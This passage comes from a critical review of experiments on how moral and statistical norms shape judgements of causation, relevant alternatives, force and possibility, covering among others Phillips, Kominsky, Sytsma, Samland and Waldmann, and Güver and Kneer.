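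All four differences are between 0.56 and 0.71 points, far smaller than those produced by the wrong acts. Phillips and colleagues had expected the task to have a weaker effect. In the pen story, writing about what a blameless Smith could have done made people more willing to say that he caused the problem, but they still tended to disagree, with an average rating of 3.04, below the middle of the scale.

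The researchers also did not ask for relevance ratings after the task, so it is unclear whether writing about Smith's other options made them seem more relevant or only brought them to mind. The task also kept participants' attention on Smith, while those who summarised the story had to cover the receptionist and the assistant as well. Kahneman and Tversky's students changed whatever they were attending to, and attention alone might make Smith seem more important here too. Asking a third group to write about the assistant's other options would have helped to check this.

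A more serious objection is that the task may prompt moral judgements, which it was meant to leave out. If a researcher asks you what else Professor Smith could have done, you may start to suspect that he ought to have done it. Justin Sytsma (2020) used the same writing task in *Resituating the Influence of Relevant Alternatives on Attributions* to test whether this explains the causal result. He concluded that writing about alternatives affects causal judgement primarily through what he calls "broadly moral evaluations". In a revised version, *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* (2023), he again supported this explanation and concluded that researchers cannot simply presume the mechanism that Phillips and colleagues proposed.

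Sytsma's result affects the step from relevance to cause, not the finding that people rate an alternative as more relevant when it undoes a wrong. If he is right, imagining that Smith left the pens alone makes people see him as more of a cause only because it makes him look a little guilty, and theories that calculate causal strength directly from imagined alternatives lose one of their few direct tests.

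### Considering an alternative and taking it seriously

The last of the five studies tried to separate the alternatives people find relevant from those they merely consider. In its scenario, Martin, a college football player, has to pass a science course to stay on the team. He takes chemistry with Professor Smith, who gives the same lectures he has given for ten years and holds one review session. Martin is sometimes tired in class and is often too busy afterwards to study on his own. He fails the course and can't play the next year.

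All 250 participants wrote about what would have happened if the professor had acted differently. Some imagined that he had made his lectures easier to understand and held extra office hours. Others imagined that he had added 30 points to each of Martin's marks and nobody else's. Everyone then rated whether the professor had partly caused Martin's failure.

Both groups had considered an alternative, and the dishonest one, extra marks, was more reliable in ensuring that Martin passed. Of those who wrote about the extra marks, 77% explicitly wrote that he would have passed, compared with 58% of those who wrote about better teaching. Yet the extra-marks group gave the professor a lower causal rating (1.50) than the better-teaching group did (2.36). When Phillips and colleagues looked only at people who had written that Martin would have passed, the gap was wider, with ratings of 1.47 and 2.87.

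So people can picture an alternative that would certainly have prevented the outcome, write it down, and still give it hardly any weight. This is the paper's best evidence that people neglect norm-violating alternatives, such as the receptionist stealing a pen from a colleague. It also shows that people can neglect an alternative even when they have thought of it, since the researchers had supplied the extra marks.

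The story about the professor is weaker evidence that people restore what should have happened. A professor who reuses his lectures may be lazy, but the story doesn't say he broke a rule. Better teaching is therefore norm-conforming only in the loose sense, unless participants thought he owed his students more. If they did, Sytsma's explanation applies again, because imagining a better teacher would make the real one look worse.

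The two alternatives differ in more than their morality. Better lectures would have come before the exams and helped Martin learn some chemistry, whereas changing the marks would have come afterwards and falsified the record. Someone deciding whether the professor caused the failure might ignore the option of changing the marks because it has nothing to do with his teaching. A fairer test would compare two changes to his teaching, one of them improper, such as giving Martin the exam questions in advance.

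### Judgements of force

If a breach makes its alternative relevant because the alternative is more normal, other kinds of normality should also make alternatives relevant. Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips (2021) later tested this in *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, using judgements about whether someone was forced to act. They begin with an older pair of stories about a hospital doctor who reluctantly obeys the chief surgeon. The order is equally binding in both stories, but people say that the doctor was forced to prescribe a drug that will help a patient he dislikes, while most say that he wasn't forced when the drug will harm a patient he likes.

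People may want to blame the doctor who does harm, and so deny him the excuse. Or they may see refusing an order to harm a patient as a real option because a good doctor would refuse. To distinguish between these explanations, Bernhard and colleagues needed stories in which nobody had done anything wrong.

In one experiment, a contestant called Joe will spend a month on a desert island for a television show. He has to leave behind one of three items, and in both versions of the story he leaves a ring. In one version, the other two items are a stuffed animal and an axe, so he could just as sensibly have left the stuffed animal. In the other, they are an axe and a fishing pole. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's agreement that Joe had to reject the ring was 95.8 when both other items were useful and 71.9 when one of them was not.

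Joe did the same thing in both versions and there was nothing to blame him for, so the change must come from the alternatives. Participants also rated how good an idea and how unusual it would have been to leave each of the other items, and once the researchers took these ratings into account, the version of the story made no further difference. But this result can also be explained without relevance. "He had to" often means "nothing else made sense", which is nearly what participants were judging when they rated how good an idea each alternative was.

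The next experiment, with 844 people in the analysis, used three stories about conventions. In one, everyone in a laboratory must wear gloves. All the other scientists wear latex gloves, and Melissa wears either latex or vinyl. Averaged over the three stories, people were more inclined to say that the character had to act that way when the act followed the convention (45.5) than when it broke it (33.6). Because the act changed along with the alternative, Bernhard and colleagues wrote three new stories that kept the act the same.

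In one of the three stories, a bodybuilder called Jacob has to lift 50-pound weights. He always uses a weight machine that sometimes jams. In one version, his other options are rusty dumbbells and a bag of dog food. In the other, they are two odd objects, such as the dog food and a jug of water. If people consider whether there was a normal alternative, they should see Jacob as more constrained when he had only odd ones. But across the three stories, average agreement that the character had to act that way was similar in both versions, at 32.3 with only odd alternatives and 31.2 with a normal one. In a preregistered replication with 765 people, agreement was slightly lower with only odd alternatives (30.7 against 34.2), but the difference was too small to mean much.

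Bernhard and colleagues still count the experiment in favour of their theory, because participants who found the alternatives more unusual were also more likely to say that the character had to act that way. That is a correlation between two ratings by the same people, and it has the same weakness as the mediation analysis. When the researchers changed the set of alternatives, it had no reliable effect. The result for Joe is stronger, because changing the alternatives there also changed the judgement.

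The final experiment returned to moral wrongs, including the captain's, and analyzed responses from 203 people. As before, people were much less inclined to say that someone had been forced to do wrong (36.0) than to do something acceptable (85.0). They also rated whether doing "something else" would have been a good idea and whether it would have been unusual. The unusualness ratings were the stronger predictor and accounted for about 23% of the effect, while the goodness ratings accounted for about 6%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

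If this is right, what people usually do matters more to these judgements than what they ought to do, even when the choice is whether to drown one's wife. But the two are hard to separate in that case, since very few captains would do it, and most alternatives people think of would be both better and more common. The pen story separates them, and there the rule alone raised relevance by 1.66 points. The four experiments on force measured how good and how usual people thought the alternatives were, but didn't measure relevance directly. Relevance was the theoretical link between those measures and the judgement.

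### Alternatives the researchers chose

In all the relevance ratings, the researchers chose which alternative Sam mentioned. Phillips and colleagues point this out and contrast their task with experiments that ask people to come up with alternatives. Someone who agrees it is relevant that Smith could have left the pens alone may not have thought of that before Sam mentioned it.

The choice of alternatives was also narrow. Participants rated only the alternative in which Smith doesn't take a pen and, in the footnote, the one in which the assistant doesn't. Sam never suggests that the department could have ordered a bigger box, or that the receptionist could have borrowed a pen from a visitor. People might find these ideas silly, or they might find the bigger box sensible, since the receptionist keeps having the same problem with the professors. Participants could be asked the Sam and Alex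 question about both alternatives, and their answers would show whether people who never mention them think they are irrelevant or haven't thought of them.

The alternatives that people come up with themselves may depend on something other than broken rules. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments on people who know something that bears on an outcome. Participants rated them as more of a cause than ignorant people who had done the same thing, although nobody meant harm or acted immorally. Participants also thought of more ways in which the knowledgeable person could have controlled the outcome. In a mediation analysis, these alternatives accounted for the higher causal ratings, though such analyses leave the direction of the effect uncertain. The results could still involve a broken norm if participants believe that a person who knows about a danger ought to act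 on it. But researchers would have to ask participants about that norm before concluding that they were restoring it.

People may also compare an act with what would have happened if nobody had acted. Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024), in *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, wrote eight stories modelled on the chairman story, in which someone pursues a selfish goal and doesn't care about the side effect. They varied whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the act broke a norm, and what would have happened by default. In each of their preregistered studies, 200 participants rated how much the person had caused the side effect.

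When things would have gone well by default, people gave more causal weight to harmful acts that broke norms, as in the earlier research. When things would have gone badly by default, they gave more weight to beneficial acts that followed norms. If Rowena's considerate act gets her group home on a bus they would otherwise have missed, the obvious comparison is with the group stuck at the bus stop. That alternative removes the good conduct and has a worse result, and the story contains no norm violation for it to correct.

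## Experiments on who or what people call the cause

Most of the evidence that people restore what should have happened consists of causal ratings. Participants agree that Professor Smith, who took pens against the rules, caused the receptionist's problem, and researchers infer that they imagined him leaving the pens alone. That inference depends on what participants take "caused" to mean. When a parent finds broken plates and asks who caused this, the children understand that the parent wants to know whose fault it is. Participants may understand the researchers' question in the same way. If so, the ratings show that people blame Smith for breaking the rule, which nobody disputes, but provide little evidence about what they imagine.

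### The gardeners and the fertiliser

Samland and Waldmann (2016) made this objection in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, using a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni. Tom, who owns the garden, has read that fertiliser is good for plants but that using more than one kind could damage them. Alex and Benni each look after a third of the plants alone and share the remaining third. They have two fertilisers, A-X200 and B-Y33, and Tom wants both gardeners to use only A-X200. Alex does, but Benni applies B-Y33, and the shared plants dry up.

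When Benni broke Tom's rule, people were more inclined to call him a cause, but no more inclined to call the chemical he had applied a cause. Samland and Waldmann thought that a counterfactual theory had to predict an increase for both. People who imagine Benni following the rule also imagine a garden without any B-Y33, so the chemical should gain as much causal credit as he does. Whether Benni knew what he was doing also affected people's judgments. His knowledge matters a great deal to whether he deserves blame, but it has no bearing on how fertiliser affects plants.

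On the pragmatic view, "cause" has two meanings, and the conversation settles which one applies. People asked whether a gardener caused some damage say whether he is accountable for it, while people asked the same about a chemical say whether it contributed.

Phillips and Kominsky repeated the experiment with an extra question. Before saying what had caused the damage, participants said whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener could have done differently. Some participants instead answered both questions about the two acts of applying fertiliser, or about the two chemicals. The story also had four versions, in which Benni decides to use B-Y33, picks it up by accident, never hears of the rule because Tom forgets to tell him, or believes a lie that Alex tells to get him into trouble. Of the 610 people recruited, 439 passed the comprehension checks.

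The causal answers matched Samland and Waldmann's. The relevance answers had a very similar pattern, varying with both the version of the mistake and the kind of thing the question was about. So people are selective about which alternatives deserve thought in much the same way as they are about causes, and a counterfactual theory can explain the original result if it accounts for that selectivity.

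But relevance answers matched causal answers much better for the gardeners (a correlation of 0.65) than for their acts (0.26) or the chemicals (0.28). If relevance drives causal judgement in general, the weak correlation for the acts is odd, since the rule was about what the gardeners did. Samland and Waldmann could also argue that the relevance question has the same ambiguity as the causal one, since "It's relevant to consider what Benni could have done differently" can be a polite way of criticising Benni.

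The versions in which Benni didn't know the rule are also a problem for the idea of restoring what should have happened. In all four versions, Benni should have used A-X200, and the shared plants would have survived if he had. In later work, Kirfel and Phillips found that people don't see someone who breaks a norm unknowingly as more of a cause than someone who keeps it. They suggest that people don't find an unwitting breach abnormal and so aren't drawn to imagine it undone. That is reasonable, but it means people respond to a person's relation to the rule and not only to whether the event met it.

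Another possibility is that people restore a different norm. When Alex lies, the obvious way to restore a norm is to imagine that he told the truth, and when Tom forgets to mention the rule, it is to imagine that he mentioned it. Both changes come earlier in the story than the fertiliser, so a person who thinks of them prefers an alternative that is both remote and norm-restoring. Answers to the question about Alex could have reflected thoughts about either his lie or his gardening, and there was no question about Tom.

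### A lever that does not work

Phillips and Kominsky's next experiment replaced the wrongdoer with a machine and the rule with a functional norm. If people use "cause" to mean "is morally responsible" when a rule is broken, a malfunction shouldn't affect whether they call the machine the cause, since they don't hold machines morally responsible.

An academic department has a vending machine with three levers. Two of them produce pencils. The third produces an eraser but often malfunctions and drops a broken pencil as well. Professor Smith, who is new, always pulls the red lever, and the administrative assistant always pulls the black one. Later a student needs a pencil for a test and can't get one. The experiment had three versions:

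- Both levers produce pencils, as they should, and everybody may take them.
- Both levers produce pencils, but faculty may not take any, and Smith knows it.
- Everybody may take pencils, but red is the faulty eraser lever. Smith wants an eraser and gets a broken pencil too.

Participants said either who had caused the problem (Smith or the assistant) or what had caused it (the red or the black lever). They could choose one or both. They answered a relevance question in the same form. The analysis covered 258 of the 403 participants.

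When Smith broke the rule, people singled out him and not his lever, and when the lever malfunctioned, they singled out the lever and not Smith. The relevance answers followed the same pattern. The malfunctioning lever failed to do what a lever for erasers should do, but this was not unusual, because the researchers had made the malfunction frequent and participants' ratings confirmed that they expected it.

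The lever result is the best evidence in the dispute that a broken norm can raise causal ratings even when nobody is guilty. Defenders of the pragmatic view can still point out that English speakers call a faulty valve "responsible" for an explosion, or even "to blame" for it, without thinking that the valve did wrong. If "cause" can mean "responsible" in that sense, the result is less surprising.

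The version with the malfunction also changes more than the norm. Smith asked for only an eraser, and the pencil came out as a by-product, so there is less reason to trace the shortage to him and more to trace it to the lever, whether or not it was meant to release pencils. A useful control would be a lever designed to release a pencil with every eraser, which would use up pencils just as fast without malfunctioning. But the effect also appears outside this story. Gill and colleagues' participants gave wires and organs higher causal ratings when they malfunctioned.

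*Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019) added an experiment in which causal structure altered the link between relevance and causal judgement. Counterfactual theories predict this, because imagining Billy outside the room makes him seem like the cause only if the motion detector would then not have gone off.

Kominsky and Phillips think only counterfactual accounts predict this. That seems too strong, because blame may also depend on causal structure. Participants blamed the victim of an attack less when a lawyer told them it would have happened whatever the victim did. Someone who takes "Billy caused it" to mean "it's Billy's fault" could likewise blame him less for an alarm that would have sounded anyway.

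### Which part of an event people change

To explain why Benni gains causal credit and his fertiliser doesn't, Phillips and Kominsky propose that people imagining an alternative change only the part of an event that the norm applies to. "Benni applies B-Y33" involves a man, an act and a chemical. If people undid the whole event, they would remove all three, so the man and the chemical should gain or lose causal credit together. If they change only the part the norm applies to, they imagine Benni choosing differently and leave the chemical as it is, with all its usual effects. In the vending machine case, a rule about who may take pencils applies to Smith, so people change what Smith does, whereas a malfunction is a defect in the lever, so they change how the lever works.

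Their third experiment tested this without a breach, using the version in which everyone may take pencils and both levers work. Some participants described how things could have gone differently so that Professor Smith didn't take a pencil. Others described how the red lever could have functioned differently so that it didn't produce one. The rest just described the story. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the professor and the lever had each caused the problem. The analysis included 423 of the 601 participants.

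| What people wrote about | Professor caused it | Red lever caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The professor acting differently | 32.99 | 10.05 |
| The lever working differently | 24.43 | 20.11 |
| The story as it happened | 18.22 | 8.62 |

Writing about the professor's alternatives raised his rating and hardly affected the lever's. Writing about the lever raised the lever's rating and may have raised the professor's a little, from 18.22 to 24.43, though Phillips and Kominsky don't report a test of that difference. All the averages are well under 50, so most people still thought that neither had caused the problem. As with the earlier writing task, the exercise may have hinted that the professor ought to have done something else, which is Sytsma's objection. It is harder to see how the exercise could have made the lever seem morally at fault.

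In the lever condition, the red lever was working as it should, so to imagine it failing to produce a pencil, people had to imagine it either breaking down or having been built for something else. At least some of them must have imagined a malfunction, which violates a functional norm, and the lever's rating more than doubled. By contrast, when Phillips and colleagues had people imagine a professor dishonestly adding 30 points to a student's marks, that alternative hardly counted. Phillips and Kominsky don't discuss the implication, which is that people told to imagine a norm-violating alternative sometimes give it weight, so "neglect" can't be a general description of what they do with such alternatives.

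The gardener story contains another alternative of this kind. If Alex had also used B-Y33, the shared plants would have received only one fertiliser and lived, but Alex would have broken Tom's rule. The question about what Alex could have done differently doesn't separate this possibility from everything else Alex might have done, including staying at home.

These are the only alternatives that participants in the 2017 experiments considered, apart from those about the assistant and the black lever. Nobody asked them whether it was relevant that the department could have stocked more pencils, or that the student could have borrowed one from a neighbour. The summary of the 2019 experiments mentions no such comparisons either, so this part of Besch and Gerstenberg's claim goes beyond the data. The experiments support the narrower claim that when a norm applies to one part of an event, people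 see alternatives to that part as relevant.

Phillips and Kominsky acknowledge that even the narrower conclusion has a gap, because nobody has a theory of how people divide events into parts. They suggest using the effects of norms to find out which parts people treat as separate. But if researchers use those effects to identify the divisions, and then use the divisions to explain the effects, almost any result would fit. Researchers first have to establish the divisions in some other way.

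### "Caused", "took" and "broke"

The pragmatic view is about the word "cause", so one way to test it is to ask about causes using other words. Most talk about causes doesn't include the word. Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, note that "cause" ranks 135th among English verbs in a large corpus, behind about 40 verbs that can describe ways of making things happen, such as "put", "cut", "build" and "kill". They cite corpus research suggesting that people use "cause" most often to say who is responsible for something bad. An experiment that only asks who "caused" a problem may therefore capture an unusual part of how people think about causes.

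Their first experiment used a version of the pen story that never says anybody took a pen. Smith and the assistant each go to the receptionist's office to look for one, and later there are none left. Participants had to infer that Smith had taken a pen and that he had caused the problem. In another story, Mr Smith borrows his wife's car and leaves her keys in a drawer, and she is late for an appointment. In a third, Alex and Benni inject a mouse. One is supposed to give it a non-lethal dose of poison and the other an antidote, but the one assigned the antidote secretly loads poison instead, and the double dose kills the mouse. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, when the person named did something allowed and when they did something forbidden.

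| Statement | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 3.70 | 5.32 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.97 | 5.82 |
| Mr Smith caused his wife to be late | 2.64 | 6.14 |
| Mr Smith made his wife late | 3.44 | 6.11 |
| Mr Smith put the keys in the drawer | 6.68 | 6.81 |
| Alex caused the mouse to die | 3.58 | 5.83 |
| Alex killed the mouse | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| Alex injected the mouse with poison | 6.00 | 5.56 |

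Norms affected judgments worded with "caused", "made" and "killed" but not those worded with "took", "put" or "injected". Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that people use causal language both to describe what happened, which norms don't affect, and to say who is responsible for a bad result, which norms affect a lot. They compare this to a trial, where the court first establishes the facts and then decides on guilt.

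(The difference for Mr Smith is probably too large. In the allowed version he had told his wife where he would leave the keys, so she had a better chance of finding them in time, and her lateness really did depend less on him.)

A defender of the counterfactual theory can answer that "took a pen" and "caused the problem" differ in something other than moral connotation. "Took a pen" describes Smith's own act and is true or false whatever the assistant does, while "caused the problem" relates his act to an outcome that also needed hers. Alternatives matter only when people have to weigh one contributing factor against another, so the theory never implied that a rule would change whether Smith *took* a pen. Schwenkler and Sievers concede this and designed their last experiment to deal with it.

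One experiment uses an animation instead of a story. A circle and a square take turns jumping onto a platform when a signal shows their shape, and each jump lifts a triangle into the air. After three rounds they both jump at once, and the triangle flies higher than usual, falls and shatters. In one version the signal calls both shapes, and in the other it calls only the circle, so the square jumps out of turn. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 319 participants for failing a check, then counted how many of the rest chose the square alone to complete each of three sentences. When the square jumped out of turn, 39% said that it alone had caused the triangle to break and 32% that it alone had broken the triangle, compared with 1% for each when its jump was allowed. For "bounced the triangle into the air", the figures were 15% when it jumped out of turn and 8% when its jump was allowed,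 which was not a significant difference.

The animation suggests that the bounce and the break differ in causal structure, although Schwenkler and Sievers say they share one because each depends on both shapes. In every earlier round a single jump was enough to lift the triangle, so the circle would have bounced it in the last round even if the square had stayed put. Only the break seems to have needed both. The bounce therefore has a disjunctive structure and the break a conjunctive one, and a rule violation raises causal ratings only in the conjunctive case. Icard and colleagues' formula also implies that the rule-breaker should get less credit for the bounce, but the small difference went the other way. The experiment would have been decisive if the triangle had needed two jumps to leave the ground.

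Their results are therefore compatible with both theories, but do limit what norms can affect. When people answer "Why are there no pens?" with "Professor Smith took one", they state a fact that no rule has changed. If norms shape this explanation, they do so by leading people to mention Smith's act and leave out the assistant's.

### Blame, responsibility and silly rules

Researchers who think that causal ratings express some kind of moral judgement disagree about whether the raters are making a mistake. According to the responsibility view, which Sytsma defends, the ordinary concept of causing something includes being responsible for it, so people who give a rule-breaker a higher rating are using the word "cause" correctly. According to the bias view, associated with the psychologist Mark Alicke, the concept is purely descriptive, and people who dislike what somebody did exaggerate that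 person's causal role to justify blaming them.

A test for bias needs a feature that makes someone look bad but has nothing to do with their responsibility for the outcome. In 1992 Alicke described a driver who has a collision while speeding home, either to hide from his parents an anniversary present or to hide a vial of cocaine. People gave the driver with the cocaine a larger causal role, which looks like bias. Sytsma later found that people also thought he was a worse driver, which would be a good reason to hold him more responsible for the crash.

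In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) asked how breaking a rule that has no connection with the harm affects who or what people call the cause. They began with an earlier result about Mark, who is rollerblading on a footpath. A cat startles a pedestrian, who steps in front of him, and they collide. Participants overwhelmingly say that the cat caused the accident, but if there is a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, they overwhelmingly say that Mark did.

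Their new story comes from a real criminal case. Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither of them knows that the powder is combustible. His cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. In one version the story doesn't mention any rules. In the others, Mark breaks one of three:

- Smoking is forbidden.
- Going topless is forbidden, and Mark attends in his underwear.
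- The organisers have asked everyone to wear a green cap, to break a world record. Mark agrees but then doesn't wear one, and the attempt fails.

In the first experiment, 195 people each read one version. In the second, 287 people saw the version without a rule and one of the other versions on the same page. The table shows how much each broken rule changed Mark's ratings, in standard deviations.

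| Rule broken | Cause: separate groups | Cause: side by side | Blame: separate groups | Blame: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Green caps | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

When different people read each version, they rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries if he broke an irrelevant rule. They did not think he knew the injuries would happen or wanted them to, so those inferences can't explain the higher ratings. When people could compare the versions, the effect of the irrelevant rules disappeared, and most gave Mark exactly the same ratings with and without them. Güver and Kneer conclude that these effects are a bias, which people correct once they notice what they are responding to.

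A fourth experiment tested whether people thought Mark had been careless. After reading about the accident, people judged it more foreseeable when he had broken a rule, but a comparison with judgements made before the outcome was known showed that this difference was largely due to hindsight. Foreseeability could not explain the effect once hindsight was accounted for.

This result fits poorly with the claim that people restore what should have happened. If Mark had followed the norm and worn a green cap, the powder would still have caught fire and caused the same injuries, yet people who read only that version give him a higher causal rating. McCloy and Byrne's participants were more discriminating when they imagined alternatives, since hardly any of them undid Alan's red light when stopping would only have made him later.

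The best reply for the counterfactual theory is probably that a broken rule makes Mark's whole conduct seem abnormal, so people imagine a better-behaved Mark who doesn't smoke in a crowd either. Or they may imagine the festival enforcing its dress code and turning him away at the gate. Both ideas are plausible, but the theory's defenders explained the gardener case by saying that people change only the part of an event to which the norm applies. If people can separate Benni from the fertiliser in his hand, they can presumably also separate Mark's cap from his cigarette.

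The result for the smoking ban was different, and it may matter more for this question. The ban's effect on causal ratings fell from 1.01 to 0.70 when people compared versions, but it stayed large, and only about a third gave Mark the same rating in both. Obeying the ban would have prevented the fire, so on reflection people kept the effect of the one breach whose repair would have made a difference. A counterfactual theory should predict this, but so does the responsibility view, because somebody who ignores a smoking ban is more responsible for a fire than somebody who forgets a cap. Blame-driven bias is a good explanation of why the caps mattered at all, but it doesn't explain well why the smoking ban still mattered after people compared versions.

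I would not read too much into the disappearance, though, because everyone saw the version without a rule first, and people who see two nearly identical stories on one page may feel they should answer consistently.

Blame also does not easily explain causal judgments about good conduct. In Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips's stories, when things would have gone badly by default, people gave more causal weight to someone whose considerate act prevented that. Alicke's account can accommodate this, because he allows that people also want to praise those whose actions they applaud, and may exaggerate a hero's causal role as readily as a villain's. But the stories varied what would have happened if nobody had acted, and it is easier to see why that should matter to people comparing the act with its absence than to people giving praise.

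### Causes that people see or learn about

All these experiments ask people to judge a story they have read. In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery (2013) argue that this is too narrow a basis for the broad conclusions some researchers draw. They oppose what they call the "Ubiquity Thesis", the idea that norms influence more or less all causal thinking. They quote Knobe and the philosopher Dean Pettit, who suspected that the influence of moral judgement on how we describe people's attitudes was "utterly pervasive".

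People also see causes, as when one billiard ball knocks another across the table, and learn them from repeated experience, as when a gardener notices over several summers which plants dry up. A moral evaluation would have to happen within about a tenth of a second to affect how someone sees a collision. Learning from experience is slow enough for norms to affect it, but Danks and colleagues report experiments in which moral considerations did not seem to influence some kinds of causal cognition.

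Someone who thinks people explain Smith's case by restoring the rule can accept all of this. Breaking Tom's rule shouldn't change whether people learn that the two fertilisers together are harmful. Hitchcock and Knobe's theory is about which factor people pick out afterwards, and explaining a bad outcome usually means making that choice in words. So the argument refutes the broadest claims but not the one about explanation.

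Danks and colleagues raise a stronger objection, citing evidence that people readily call something a cause even when it never appears in the alternatives they come up with on their own. This agrees with Byrne's account, in which people name the drunk driver as the cause of Mr Jones's death but wish that Mr Jones had taken his usual road. If people can call one thing the cause while imagining a change to something else, a high causal rating is weak evidence that they imagined the breach undone.

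Animations let researchers make the agent and object cases more alike without using a story. González, Gerstenberg and Phillips (2023) showed people the same simulated physical event, with the moving shape presented as either a living agent or an object. People rated the agent as more of a cause than the object and judged that the outcome depended more on it. Differences in judged dependence statistically accounted for the difference in causal ratings, but, as with the other mediation analyses, this can't settle which judgement came first. When the animations also fixed what would have happened otherwise, being an agent made no difference by itself, but an immoral agent got a higher causal rating for a destructive outcome than an object that did the same thing.

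People plausibly find it easier to imagine an agent choosing differently than a ball rolling somewhere else. That would help explain why a person's breach stands out against background conditions, such as the number of pens in a box, even before anyone considers the rule.

### Children's causes

If adults call a rule-breaker the cause *because* they imagine the rule kept, then children should start doing both at about the same age. The evidence so far suggests that they don't. In Genç and Nyhout's study, children asked how a teacher could have got a pencil were more likely than not to undo the broken rule from the age of about six and a quarter. But other researchers asked 96 children aged five to seven to explain an outcome that a normal and an abnormal factor had jointly produced, and in the early experiments the children chose only the normal factor. They did this whether the outcome needed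 both factors or only one, while adults' explanations changed with the causal structure.

Children of this age may not have understood how the two factors combined. In a further experiment, where the mechanism was more intuitive and the researchers explained it, children were more likely to choose the abnormal factor when the outcome needed both. This is closer to the adult pattern, and it suggests that children need to understand the causal structure to select a cause, but may not need to understand it to say what could have happened differently. For example, a child can see that Freddie should have left the pencil alone without working out whether Oliver's pencil mattered too.

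The comparison is rough, because an abnormal factor in a causal task needn't be a broken rule, and Genç and Nyhout's participants undid broken habits less often than broken rules and began doing so at a later age. For a closer comparison, the same children would have to hear the same story, say what could have gone differently, and then say why the teacher had no pencil.

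## Judgements of possibility made under time pressure

People who wrote about a professor secretly raising one student's marks considered that alternative because the researchers had told them to, but they gave it hardly any weight. Without such an instruction, a dishonest remedy may drop out of consideration much earlier. The receptionist could have stolen a pen from a colleague's bag, but perhaps people don't see this as possible at all.

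People decide quickly and with little effort who caused something or whether somebody acted freely. If those judgements depend on alternatives, people can't be working through the alternatives one by one. They must have some ready-made sense of what is possible, which may differ from what they would say after thinking about it. Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested this idea in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* by giving people a deadline for judging what is possible.

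### Josh and the airport

In one of the stories, Josh is on his way to catch a flight to a hunting safari when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants judged whether it would be possible or impossible for him to do various things. Phillips (2017) gives one example of each kind in a blog post:

- Hail a taxi (ordinary).
- Fix the car by banging on it (improbable).
- Sell the car for a ride to the airport (irrational).
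- Sneak onto public transport (immoral).
- Teleport to the airport (physically impossible).

The first study used 144 such actions. Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge each one, and the other half had no time limit. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, by Phillips in TheScienceBreaker, reports that people in a hurry called the immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those without a deadline rarely did. The deadline made no real difference to judgements of ordinary actions, and its effect was larger for immoral actions than for irrational ones.

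Even with only a second and a half to think, people accepted a wrong or foolish action as possible about six times in ten. The action was already on the screen in front of them, so the study shows how readily people reject a bad option that somebody has suggested, not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

The second study replaced "possible" with other words, asking, for example, what Josh "could", "might" or "may" do. When people had to answer quickly, their answers to all these questions moved closer to other people's answers about what he "ought" to do.

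The third study linked the quick answers to judgements about whether circumstances had forced somebody to act. Phillips and Cushman found that these judgements rely entirely on people's first impression of what is possible, not on their considered view. The difference matters in the case of the captain in the storm. On reflection, either version of the captain could have thrown nothing overboard. But keeping the cargo and going down with it is foolish, so people may dismiss that option at once and conclude that he had to throw the cargo. Refusing to drown his wife is what a decent man would do, so people still see that option as possible, and he seems to have had a choice.

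### What a quick "impossible" means

Guessing under a deadline doesn't seem to explain the results, because it would push all the answers towards the middle, and the answers about ordinary actions didn't move. Some answers did shift towards the middle under pressure: immoral and irrational actions, which people normally call possible, seemed less possible, and physically impossible ones seemed more possible.

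Acierno, Mischel and Phillips give a better argument against guessing in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*. They wrote 12 stories, each with 20 actions to judge. In one, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and finds, just before serving it, that it contains nuts, which one of the children is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead, postpone the party for a month, lie that the cake is nut-free, discover a nut-free cake in the house, or zap the nuts out of it. The researchers asked 192 people which actions were possible. As before, faster answers ruled out more of the immoral and irrational actions.

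Another 584 people judged whether the same actions were right, answering one of five questions, such as whether the action was "morally acceptable" or "should be done". Answering fast made the answers to different questions more alike, whereas guessing would have made them less alike. For immoral actions, the average correlation between the answers to two different moral questions was 0.23 when people answered slowly and 0.83 when they answered fast.

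People in a hurry were also more likely to say that improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions were not permissible, even though there would be nothing morally wrong with, say, Emily finding a spare cake in the cupboard. Time pressure did not change their judgements of immoral actions. People therefore seem to sort actions into normal and abnormal first, and only later work out what is wrong with the abnormal ones. This fits Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal that people put all kinds of norm on a single scale. It gives less support to the view that broken rules have a special place in this first sorting.

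The materials make it hard to separate the effects of rules and rarity. Before the main studies, 240 other people rated the actions and found the immoral ones almost as improbable as the ones written to be improbable. Emily's lie is both wrong and unusual, unlike Professor Smith's taking a pen, so it can't show that rules have a separate effect.

Participants may also mean something different by "impossible" than the researcher does. English speakers say "you can't do that" about both lying and levitating, and someone with a second to answer may not stop to check which sense is intended. Cushman seems to accept something close to this. He told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that when ordinary people call things impossible, they want to be practical and spend their time on options worth considering, whereas scientists try to be perfectly accurate. If he is right, a quick "impossible" is roughly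 the same judgement as the relevance ratings that Sam and Alex's participants gave to alternatives. The deadline then adds a useful fact about speed, but it does not show that people fail to see that the receptionist *could* steal.

### Killing in war

The best independent test is Watkins and Brandt's (2019) *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected data. It repeated the procedure and again found that people under time pressure treat immoral actions as impossible. The effect varied with how bad the action was, for example, between killing a person and torturing a child.

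Another reason Watkins and Brandt chose war is that its rules allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If people's first impression of what is possible follows the rules in force, killing a combatant should seem more possible in a war story than killing somebody does in ordinary life. The war setting did not change the effect in the way they had expected.

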